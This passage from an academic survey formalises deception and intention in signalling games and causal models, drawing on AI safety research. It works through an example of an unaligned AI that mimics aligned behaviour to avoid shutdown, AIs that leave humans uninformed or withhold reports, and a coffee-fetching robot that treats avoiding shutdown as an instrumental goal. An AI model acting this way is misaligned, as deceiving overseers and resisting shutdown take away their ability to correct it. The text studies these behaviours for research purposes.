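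Other philosophers have tried to define deception by how a population uses a signal. Godfrey-Smith suggested that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signalling arrangement by becoming more common. This happens when the sender's and receiver's interests are directly opposed. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, model senders who report a coin toss and gain only if the receiver gets it wrong. In a very large population, believers become rarer whenever liars are in the majority, which removes the benefit of lying, and the shares of liars and believers rise and fall in cycles. But when interests partly coincide, the receiver may have no better option than to keep responding as before. Martínez, in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, constructs games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining communication.

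In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), Gregory McWhirter compares an individual sender with the population. Roughly, a sender misuses a signal if the signal is a worse guide to the truth when it comes from that sender than when it comes from the average sender. The receiver knows only the average sender's policy. In the war game, a weak sender that defended would be misusing the signal if nearly all weak senders retreated, but not if they all defended. So on this account a practice stops being deceptive once everyone has adopted it, even though the targets still spare weak senders.

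### Fair arrangements with deceptive signals

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises another objection, which applies even to the repaired definition. He treats sender and receiver as joint operators of a channel that turns states into actions, then asks which channels serve both well.

In the mating game, the equilibrium with the shared signal is the best possible outcome for the female, with average payoffs of 10 for her and 8.7 for the male. Another equilibrium is the best possible for him. In it, amphibious females share a signal with aquatic ones, he never goes to the beach, and the payoffs are 4.7 for her and 10 for him. A channel halfway between the two has the pair go to the beach 70% of the time if she is terrestrial and 30% of the time if she is amphibious, and otherwise to the place that suits him best. The payoffs are then 7.3 for her and 9.3 for him, and no other channel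 could improve one agent's payoff without reducing the other's.

The pair can implement this compromise with one signal for each place. The "beach" signal comes from a terrestrial female with probability 0.7 and from an amphibious one with probability 0.3. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.3, she gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. The signal is then deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez finds that it is also misleading by three accuracy measures. So a designer who tries to divide the gains fairly could end up with a deceptive signal.

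Martínez doesn't dispute that misleading for gain is a large part of what people mean by deception, but he denies that it shows exploitation. He argues that if the female manipulates the male in the equilibrium that suits her, then the male also manipulates the female in the equilibrium that suits him, by refusing to go to the beach.

One can reply that an arrangement may be fair on average and still contain individual acts of deception, as a poker game does. The compromise also isn't an equilibrium, because an amphibious female would do better to send the "beach" signal every time, so she would keep to it only if something made her. The objection therefore gives more reason to use the definition carefully than to reject it. A deceptive signal does not establish that one agent is taking advantage of the other, because that depends on the whole pattern of states and actions.

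### The deception incentive

In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) look at whether the target behaves as it would if it saw the truth, because their games have no variable for what an agent believes. They build their definition of deception in three steps, each of which applies to a particular equilibrium.

1. The sender has an *influence incentive* over the target's decision if it has some other policy, which is not a best response to the target's current one, that would have changed the decision. The change must occur whichever best response the target makes to that other policy.
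2. The sender has a *signalling incentive* about a variable *V* if it has an influence incentive in the actual game, but would have none, in any equilibrium, if the target could observe *V*.
3. The sender has a *deception incentive* about *V* if it has a signalling incentive and the target's decision differs from every best response that the target could make to the same sender if it observed *V*.

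Both later steps add a counterfactual observation of *V*. In the signalling test, both agents know about this link and can settle on new policies, whereas in the deception test the sender's policy stays fixed and only the target responds.

The second step is meant to isolate influence that works through information about *V*. If the sender could still change the decision after the target had seen *V*, it must have some other means of influence.

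Ward and colleagues illustrate the steps with a shutdown game, adapted from the same original as the war game. An AI is aligned with a human's preferences (*V* = 1) or unaligned (*V* = −1), with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It either helps (*D*_S = 1) or does not (*D*_S = −1). The human sees the AI's choice and either leaves it running (*D*_T = 1) or shuts it down (*D*_T = −1). The AI's utility is *V*·*D*_S + 10·*D*_T and the human's is *V*·*D*_T. An aligned AI prefers to help and an unaligned one prefers not to, but both gain far more utility from being left running.

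| AI's type and action | Human leaves it on (AI, human) | Human shuts it down (AI, human) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned, does not help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned, does not help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

In the equilibrium they analyse, the AI always helps and the human shuts it down only if it doesn't help. An unaligned AI gets a payoff of 9 by helping and would get −9 otherwise.

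The human is indifferent in this equilibrium. Help comes equally often from aligned and unaligned AIs, so leaving the AI on is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as shutting it down. The equilibrium exists only because the human breaks the tie by leaving the AI on. The human would strictly prefer to leave a helpful AI running if aligned AIs were slightly more common, but would shut it down if they were slightly less common, and the equilibrium would disappear. Whether the AI's behaviour counts as deception doesn't depend on the tie, because a human who could see the AI's type would act differently regardless.

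The AI has an influence incentive. If it helped only when aligned, the human's only best response would be to shut it down whenever it didn't help, which is half the time instead of never. This incentive would vanish if the human could see the AI's type, since the human would then shut down exactly the unaligned AIs, whatever they did. The AI therefore has a signalling incentive, even though its actual signal contains no information. The term also covers an incentive not to inform. Finally, the AI has a deception incentive, because the human never shuts it down in equilibrium but would shut down every unaligned AI if the human could see its type.

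### When truth is best for the target

Ward and colleagues call a sender's policy truthful about *V* if the target acts as though it had observed *V*, whatever best responses the other agents make. No agent has an incentive to signal *V* to a target that already observes it, so no agent can have an incentive to deceive that target about *V*. They prove that, in a two-player game with a signalling incentive, there is a deception incentive if and only if the sender's policy is not truthful.

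The theorem does not extend to three players. A truthful policy has to inform the target under every best response by the others. With a third agent, a policy might inform the target in the equilibrium the agents actually play but not under some other best responses. The policy would then not be truthful, even though there would be no deception incentive.

Another theorem is that if the sender affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, the target does at least as well when the sender is truthful as under any other sender policy. The proof starts from the fact that free information can't hurt an agent that can ignore it, as long as everyone else's policy stays the same. A target that observes *V* can still use any policy it had before, and may find a better one. A truthful sender gives the target the same benefit as observing *V*. In the shutdown game, the human gets 0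 in equilibrium and would get 1 if the AI were truthful.

The condition matters because a deceptive action may also be useful to the target. Suppose the human also gained 2 whenever the AI helped and lost 2 whenever it didn't. With a truthful AI, these extra gains and losses would cancel and the human would still get 1. With the AI that always helps, the human would get 0 + 2 = 2 and so would be better off deceived.

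The theorem also requires *V* to be the only thing the target would want to learn from the sender. Suppose a target guesses the results of two fair coin flips, scoring 1 for getting the first right and 3 for the second, and the sender sees both but can report only one. If *V* is the first coin, reporting it truthfully gives the target an expected score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while reporting the second coin truthfully gives 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The theorem holds in the shutdown game because the human lacks only one fact in that game.

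The definition can also fail when several facts are hidden. Suppose a buyer wants a machine only if it is both sound and legally owned, most machines are both, and the seller always says that everything is fine. If the buyer could see that the machine was sound, the seller could still influence the purchase by what it said about ownership. The seller therefore has no signalling incentive about soundness, and by the same reasoning none about ownership. Under the definition, it deceives the buyer about neither fact, although the buyer may be misled about both. A modeller can fix this by combining the two facts into one variable, but has to notice the problem first. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, influence through information is hard to separate from influence by other means without modelling beliefs.

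### Side effects and withheld reports

Two examples in *A Causal Perspective* test how broadly the definition applies. In one, SmartVault, adapted from a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI sees whether a diamond is in a vault. It can state the answer plainly or give a more accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The AI gets a reward of 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for a plain statement. The human, who thinks the diamond is equally likely to be there or not, gets a reward of 1 for guessing correctly.

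In every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates and the human learns nothing. If the AI had stated the answer, the human would have guessed correctly, so the AI has an influence incentive. If the human could see the diamond, the AI's choice would no longer matter, so the AI also has a signalling incentive. The human would also guess differently if they could see the diamond. The AI therefore meets all the conditions for having an incentive to deceive the human, although its payoff is the same whether the human guesses right or wrong.

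Ward and colleagues describe this as deception that arises as a side effect. "Incentive" is a strange word for it, since the AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance. The classification is more useful as a warning to the designer that the AI's reward leaves the human uninformed.

In the other example, an AI can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The report predicts an incoming nuclear attack with probability *p*. A human commander wants to launch a strike if and only if the report predicts an attack. The commander gets 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one. The AI always wants to avoid a launch, and gets 1 if there is none and −1 if there is one.

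Without the report, the commander acts on the prior. If *p* is 0.7, the commander would launch for certain, so the AI delivers the report, which reduces the chance of a launch to 0.7. The commander then acts on the truth, and there is no deception incentive. If *p* is 0.3, an uninformed commander would not launch. Delivering the report would raise the chance of a launch from 0 to 0.3, so the AI withholds it, and there is a deception incentive. At exactly 0.5, only some equilibria have a deception incentive.

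The AI has the same goal, options and ignorance in both cases. Whether it counts as deceiving the commander depends on whether the prior is above or below 0.5, because this determines whether informing the commander or keeping it uninformed better serves the AI's goal. The difference does matter to the commander. With *p* at 0.3, the commander gets 0.4 on average without the report and would get 1 with it. But it is odd to say that the AI deceives the commander about something the AI does not know, when the commander can see that no report has arrived.

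Ward and colleagues suggest a narrower definition of deception based on honesty, which requires an agent to signal accurately what it has observed. Under this definition, the withheld report would not count as deception. They prefer truthfulness when the stakes are high, because an agent could pass a test of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. They also suggest that an account of intention could distinguish deliberate deception from deception that occurs as a side effect.

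### Deception as regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by how much worse off the listener is for having heard the speaker. Their model is a conversation in several steps. The speaker sees the state of the world and sends messages. The listener updates its beliefs using its own model of how the speaker behaves, which may be wrong, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. If *s* is the state, *b*₀ the listener's prior belief, *b*ₜ its belief after the messages up to step *t*, and *r* its reward, then

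Regret = Σₜ E[*r*(*s*, *a*ₜ) | acting on *b*₀] − Σₜ E[*r*(*s*, *a*ₜ) | acting on *b*ₜ].

The speaker is deceptive if this is positive, neutral if it is zero and altruistic if it is negative. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make a positive value a gain for the listener. The order here follows the accompanying text, which calls positive regret deceptive.)

The result depends on what *r* stands for. "Task" reward is what the listener gains or loses from its actions, and "belief" reward is the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If accuracy means the probability that the buyer assigns to the truth, the two versions give the following results for the worn machine in the earlier example.

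| Seller's statement about the worn machine | Task regret | Belief regret |
|---|---|---|
| "It is worn" | 0 | −0.67 |
| "It is not broken" | 1 | −0.17 |
| "It is broken" | 0 | 0.33 |
| "It is good" | 1 | 0.33 |

Task regret detects the selective truth but not the harmless lie, and belief regret does the reverse. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore combine the two measures, using regression to learn the weights.

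They then compared the scores with human judgements in three settings: a seller describing a house to a buyer, a nutritionist advising a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. A language model turned the speaker's actions into ordinary sentences, and fifty people each rated ten random interactions per setting, 1,500 in all, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Three language models also rated the interactions. The table gives the correlation of each score with the human ratings.

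| Score | House sale | Nutrition advice | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Both combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Rating by GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Rating by LLaMa | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Rating by Google Bard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings more closely than task regret did in every setting, which suggests that people judge deception more by what the listener is led to believe than by how much worse the listener does at the task. The combined score matched the ratings best, though some improvement is expected when a regression chooses the weights. Even so, a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and 0.37 for about a seventh. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be noisy when it is unclear how the listener interprets the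 speaker. The language models date from 2023, so their poor results are weak evidence about current models.

The formula ignores the speaker's gain and purpose, so a careless speaker can score as high as a dishonest one. It can also penalise a truthful speaker who is unable to say enough. For example, someone who can mention only one feature of a house, and truthfully mentions the extra bedroom, may lead the buyer to waste an afternoon on a viewing. Conversely, a lie that happens to steer the listener to a better action has negative task regret and counts as altruistic. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that a careful choice of reward can deal with white lies and misleading truths, but this leaves the hardest part of the definition to whoever chooses the reward.

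### The same cases under each test

The next table applies the tests to cases from this section and the earlier ones. "Accuracy" refers to the repaired version of Skyrms's test.

| Case | Skyrms | Accuracy | Deception incentive | Task regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak sender defends in the war game | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| An amphibious female sends the shared signal | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| A seller calls a worn machine "not broken" | Yes | No | Not defined | 1 |
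| The SmartVault AI answers in coordinates | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| An AI withholds a report, prior below 0.5 | No | No | Yes | 0 |

The war game is a difficult case for any test that uses the target's prior as its baseline. When a weak sender defends, the target's beliefs don't change, and the target would have spared the sender anyway, so Skyrms's test, the accuracy test and the regret formula all detect no deception. None of these tests has an equivalent of Carson's clause about continuing in a false belief.

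The deception incentive definition detects the bluff because it compares the target with one that sees the truth. The same comparison makes the definition very broad, so it also finds an incentive in the war game's other equilibrium, where everyone retreats and a weak sender is doing what it prefers. It finds none in the worn machine case, but only because it assumes that the target responds optimally to the sender's policy, which the credulous buyer doesn't do. This assumption leaves a serious gap if the likely victims are naive.

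How the female's signal is classified depends on whether a test looks at one round or at the average. Without a signal, the male would choose the water, which is ideal with an amphibious female, so in that state the signal leaves him 2 worse off, while with a terrestrial female it leaves him 8 better off. Averaged over all three types, his regret is −2, so the same policy is classified as altruistic.

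### A definition that restores the sender's gain

A more recent definition, from the survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), combines parts of these accounts. It classifies a signal as deceptive if the receiver's response brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's own.

A weak sender that defends in the war game meets all three. The SmartVault AI does not, because it gains nothing from the human's guess. The AI that withholds the report does not either, because it knows no more about the contents than the commander does.

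Chen and colleagues separate deception from error by looking for signs of strategy in the behaviour, without asking about intentions. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it should recur in similar situations, and experiments should show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. A language model would meet this standard if it reliably invented references whenever doing so won it approval, but not if it invented one because it had no real reference and happened to please the user.

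The definition is still broad in some respects. A seller that names a price without revealing the lowest it would accept satisfies all three conditions, though most people would call this bargaining rather than deception. The survey also gives Bayesian persuasion as an example of deception, but Bayesian persuasion does not fit the survey's definition. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor has no private information, so the prosecutor and the judge always hold the same belief about the defendant's guilt.

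## Intention in causal models

The SmartVault AI gives the human a useless answer but gains nothing from the human's ignorance. Another AI might give the same answer because it benefits when the human guesses wrong. A definition based only on effects can't distinguish these two cases. With a causal model, we can distinguish them without making any claim about a machine's inner life, by checking whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did.

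Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes consensus as an open problem and notes that a textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to reach it "the road to hell".

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines intention for an agent that maximizes expected utility given its own beliefs about cause and effect. The agent intends an action if it has at least two options and no other option has a higher expected utility. For example, a person having an epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because they have no alternative.

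The definition of intending an outcome has two more steps. The first finds the variables that the agent intends to affect. The test holds a set of variables at the values they would have under the agent's actual action, while the agent does something else. If the alternative is now at least as good for the agent, the agent's reason for acting was its effect on those variables. No smaller set of variables may pass the same test. The alternatives come from a "reference set", which often contains only the option of doing nothing.

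The second step identifies the intended value. Of the values the agent considers possible, it intends the one that would give it the highest expected utility. For example, suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation is dangerous. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but survival would give the doctor higher expected utility than death, so the doctor doesn't intend death even if the patient dies.

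*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) identifies a fault in the second step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. It describes a recommender algorithm that earns utility when a user watches its videos. The user watches anything that suits their taste or is addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm correctly believes it cannot influence. The algorithm intends to affect how much the user watches, and the best possible value occurs when the user is asleep. The definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, and that it does not intend the user to watch while awake, although this is why it chose those videos.

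Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also question whether people intend unlikely outcomes. They find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, and suggest that "hopes" is a better word.

### One outcome, several reasons, particular settings

Ward and colleagues keep the idea behind the first step but apply it to particular outcomes and drop the requirement that the outcome be the best possible. They build up their definition in three versions.

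In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for it, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome. In the first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to him, so he gains 40 from the fire. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he could keep the garage and gain 100, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, keeping the garage would still gain him nothing and he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

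An agent can also intend one outcome and cause its opposite. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because a guarantee that the patient would die without surgery would not make withholding it as good as operating. Withholding surgery would be as good as operating if the patient were guaranteed to live without it, so if the patient had survived, the robot would have caused this intentionally.

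The simple version fails when an agent acts for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6. She wouldn't donate for any one benefit alone, but together they make donating worth 12 − 6 = 6. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate, and the simple version therefore implies that she intends none of the benefits. If two were certain anyway, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would no longer donate.

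The second version therefore also counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass the test together, as long as no smaller part of that set passes. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. Without the condition about smaller sets, every by-product of the donation would count as intended, including a newsletter that the charity signs her up for and she doesn't care about. A guarantee of two benefits plus the newsletter would also remove her reason to donate, but the condition excludes the newsletter because the two benefits are enough without it.

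The third version deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. Suppose 80% of the signals arrive, and the submarines pick a direction at random when a signal doesn't. The spy then gets them into the minefield 90% of the time, 80% through the signal and 10% by luck. If the spy signaled the safe direction instead, they would enter the minefield only in the lucky 10% of cases. To make this alternative just as good, one only needs to guarantee the result in the cases where the signal arrives. The spy therefore doesn't intentionally cause the lucky cases, which would have happened anyway.

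The full definition combines these conditions. A setting is one complete way for all the background randomness to turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a given setting if that variable and setting belong to a set of variables *Y*, each with its own set of settings *w*, such that for some alternative policy π′

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with each *Y* held at its value under π in its settings *w*],

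and no smaller sets of variables or settings satisfy this.

An agent can therefore intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome. This removes the fault in the earlier definition. When the user falls asleep, the videos play regardless of what the algorithm has chosen, so the algorithm doesn't intend them to play.

If the target's policy in the war game stays fixed, always defending is worth 2.9 to the sender and honest signalling 2.8. If the target were certain to spare a weak sender, honest signalling would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3, and the sender would have no reason to bluff. The sender therefore intends the target to spare it when it is weak. When the sender is strong, it defends and the target spares it under both policies, so this comparison does not show any intention.

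### Means and ends in the graph

Part of the test requires only the model's graph. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a directed path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. In Bob's case, arrows run from the fire to the insurance payment and from there to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to Alice's car, but none leads from the car to his utility, so he can't intend the fire's effect on the car. The SmartVault AI can influence the human's guess, but the guess doesn't affect its reward, so it can't intend the human to guess wrong.

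The graph can rule out an intention but can't establish one. Ward and colleagues show that for any graph with such a path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs would make the outcome intended. With other choices, the outcome might not be intended.

The criterion also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends them all, including avoiding shutdown. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals and worry about them because a harmless final goal can lead to harmful instrumental ones. An earlier formalization of instrumental goals, the instrumental control incentive, has the same graphical criterion. The incentive concerns whether an agent with an optimal policy would gain or lose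 if its decision affected one variable differently while its other effects stayed the same, whereas intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far, the causal model has represented the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues call intention defined in such a model subjective intention. They show why the agent's beliefs matter with a case from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model of the world, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

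Researchers can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also define behavioural intention. Observers guarantee an outcome in the actual environment and check whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome, again provided that no smaller guarantee would have changed its policy. This test doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function.

The two definitions coincide under two conditions. First, the agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it would choose the best policy after any change to the environment. Second, to rule out ties, it must prefer its actual policy to the alternative only when that policy earns strictly more. If the patient were certain to survive without surgery, and surgery had no downside, the robot surgeon would be indifferent between operating and not operating. The subjective definition would still count survival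 as intended, because the alternative need only be just as good. But if the robot kept operating anyway, its behaviour would not change.

No real system is optimal after every possible change. The behavioural definition may therefore attribute intentions to a very broad range of adaptive systems. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a utility maximizer.

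### An agent that ignores coins

They first apply the behavioural test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

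Ward and colleagues conclude that the first agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept the same policy when the coin was easy to get. An agent trained with coins in different places changes its route to reach them, so it did intend to get them.

Success rates alone would not reveal this difference, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the end. It got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the gap may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

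The result shows at most that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, so the conclusion about intention is weaker than it sounds. The definition requires an intervention that guarantees the agent gets the coin whatever it does. Ward and colleagues describe the intervention as placing the coin directly in front of the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues report placing it at random, and neither placement quite guarantees this. Checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin is also infeasible.

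Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption of optimality. Their agent had a component called a critic, which estimated how valuable each situation was, and its estimates were highest at the wall that ended the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimates would suggest that the agent aimed to reach the wall, but its behaviour would suggest that it aimed to keep moving right. An agent that isn't optimal even by its own estimates may therefore have different intentions under the two definitions.

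### Conversations with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They gave it a prompt, added a fact that made some outcome certain, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed. These were individual demonstrations without repeated trials, so they don't show how often the reply would change.

| GPT-4's task | Fact added | Change in the reply | Intended outcome, according to the test |
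|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a user who may be having a heart attack | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of urging the user to get emergency help | The user gets medical help |
| Get the user to say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | Stops hinting | The user says "banana" |
| Get the user to say "banana" | The user mentions an apple | None, keeps hinting | Not "apple" |
| Translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make C-4 | Refuses instead of translating | The user learns to make C-4 |

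In a variant of the banana task, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then switched to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step.

The result for C-4 looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized the French text as instructions for making an explosive until the user named the explosive, in which case the example resembles that of Louis, who didn't recognize his uncle. Or GPT-4 may have recognized the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

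Both explanations point to a general difficulty in applying the test to language models. The test requires the observer to fix one outcome and leave everything else unchanged, but the experiments fixed outcomes only by adding words to the prompt, which can also change what the model recognizes or which of its goals takes priority. The "ambulance" and "banana" results could have the same problem, although the simpler explanation of those results is more convincing.

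It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. A policy specifies a reply to every possible prompt, so a model that answers two prompts differently may be following the same policy. For the demonstrations, Ward and colleagues treat a reply with a different meaning as a new policy, and they acknowledge that the formal terms may not fit language models well.

### Side effects that the agent foresees

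Lawyers would call everything discussed so far direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the outcome, at least as a means. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, explains why the law goes beyond direct intent. For example, the owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, but would be just as happy if the passengers survived. Under both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and the 2024 definition, the owner doesn't intend their deaths.

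Courts deal with such cases through indirect, or oblique, intent. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it. In Ashton's formal version, an agent that directly intends one outcome also obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of the side effect is above a threshold, either given the agent's action alone or given that the action also brings about the intended outcome.

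The second clause covers incompetent bombers. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But the passengers die whenever the owner collects the insurance, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. Without this clause, an agent could escape responsibility by choosing a method that rarely works.

Ashton's test for side effects doesn't use the agent's utility function, although establishing the direct intention does. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) argues that oblique intent should be easier to establish in an algorithm, and that oblique intent will often be enough for a court. But the definition is also much broader. Ashton points out that the bomber who skips a shopping trip to plant the bomb also obliquely intends not to go shopping. If the SmartVault AI can foresee that its coordinates will leave the human uninformed, it obliquely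 intends that outcome too.

Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude oblique intent. This suits a study of an agent's goals, but an engineer who relied on their definition alone would miss any harm that an agent foresees but doesn't care about.

### How the model affects the answer

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on the choice of causal model. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and the man dying, the person who diverts it intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable represents both, the person intends the death.

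Minimal sets can also leave out something that the agent clearly wants. For example, a student values good grades at 10 and a job at 10, and studying lowers utility by 1. Good grades lead to the job, so studying gives a utility of 19. If good grades were certain anyway, the job would follow and not studying would give 20. Good grades therefore pass the test on their own, and no minimal set contains the job. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the student doesn't intend to get the job, and the 2024 definition has the same consequence because it keeps the same condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, but a modeller has to know to add it.

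What the recommender intends also depends on which alternative policies it is compared with. Suppose it shows addictive videos. If the alternative is to show videos that the user won't watch, it intends the user to watch. If the only alternative is to show videos that suit the user's taste, it intends nothing, because that policy would earn it exactly as much even with no outcome guaranteed.

The 2024 definition also covers only a single decision, though choosing a policy for a long task can count as one. But with several agents, the others' policies have to be treated as part of the fixed environment, as the target's was in the war game calculation above. A target that knew the sender was choosing between policies might respond differently to each one, and the definition doesn't specify how to handle this. Ward and colleagues leave models with more than one decision to future work.

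### Can language models intend anything?

Some philosophers would reject the question of what GPT-4 intended. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models lack the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested that a very light intention might be enough, such as a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. The 2025 paper replies that speakers often need a more specific intention to settle what an ambiguous phrase refers to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this wouldn't show that the model connects them to those things on purpose.

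These objections concern a richer notion of intention than the behavioural one. A system that means nothing by its words could still change its behaviour whenever an outcome is guaranteed. The objections are still a reason not to infer blame or understanding from a positive test result.

Doubts about whether an agent has beliefs are harder to set aside, because the formal definition itself relies on the agent having a causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal account by R. A. Duff, in which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that its action might produce it, and acts because of that belief. A reward for the result can plausibly stand in for wanting it, and training makes actions that tend to produce the result more likely. But some reinforcement-learning agents learn which actions lead to reward without learning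 a model of what those actions cause, and the paper concedes that attributing beliefs to them may be using the word too loosely. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to new tasks for their theorem to apply approximately, but they concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way.

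## Deception as intentionally causing a false belief

Carson's definition of deception requires an intention in the deceiver and a false belief in the target, and an observer can't see either of these inside a program. Ward and colleagues, in their 2023 definition, infer both from how the agents behave. A sender deceives a target about a proposition φ, such as "the sender is strong", if

1. the sender intends to bring about the target's decision;
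2. the target believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the sender does not believe φ.

Formal definitions differ over the third condition. The survey *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) distinguishes a sender that believes φ is false from one that merely doesn't believe φ is true. Ward and colleagues use the weaker requirement, which covers Michael, who tells Gertrude that a bridge is safe without having an opinion on whether it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the search for language in apes, sets a stricter standard by requiring a deceiver to privately hold an accurate representation of the facts, which Michael lacks.

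### Belief as acceptance

In the 2023 definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The test compares the agent's decisions with and without an added information link that shows it whether φ is true. Ward and colleagues equate belief with acting as though a proposition were certain, which philosophers call "acceptance" and distinguish from belief.

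They argue that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. In the war game, the sender benefits equally from the target holding off whether the target is 60% or 99% sure of the sender's strength. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. It attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict the system's behaviour. The rival view is that a believer must have some internal structure that represents the proposition.

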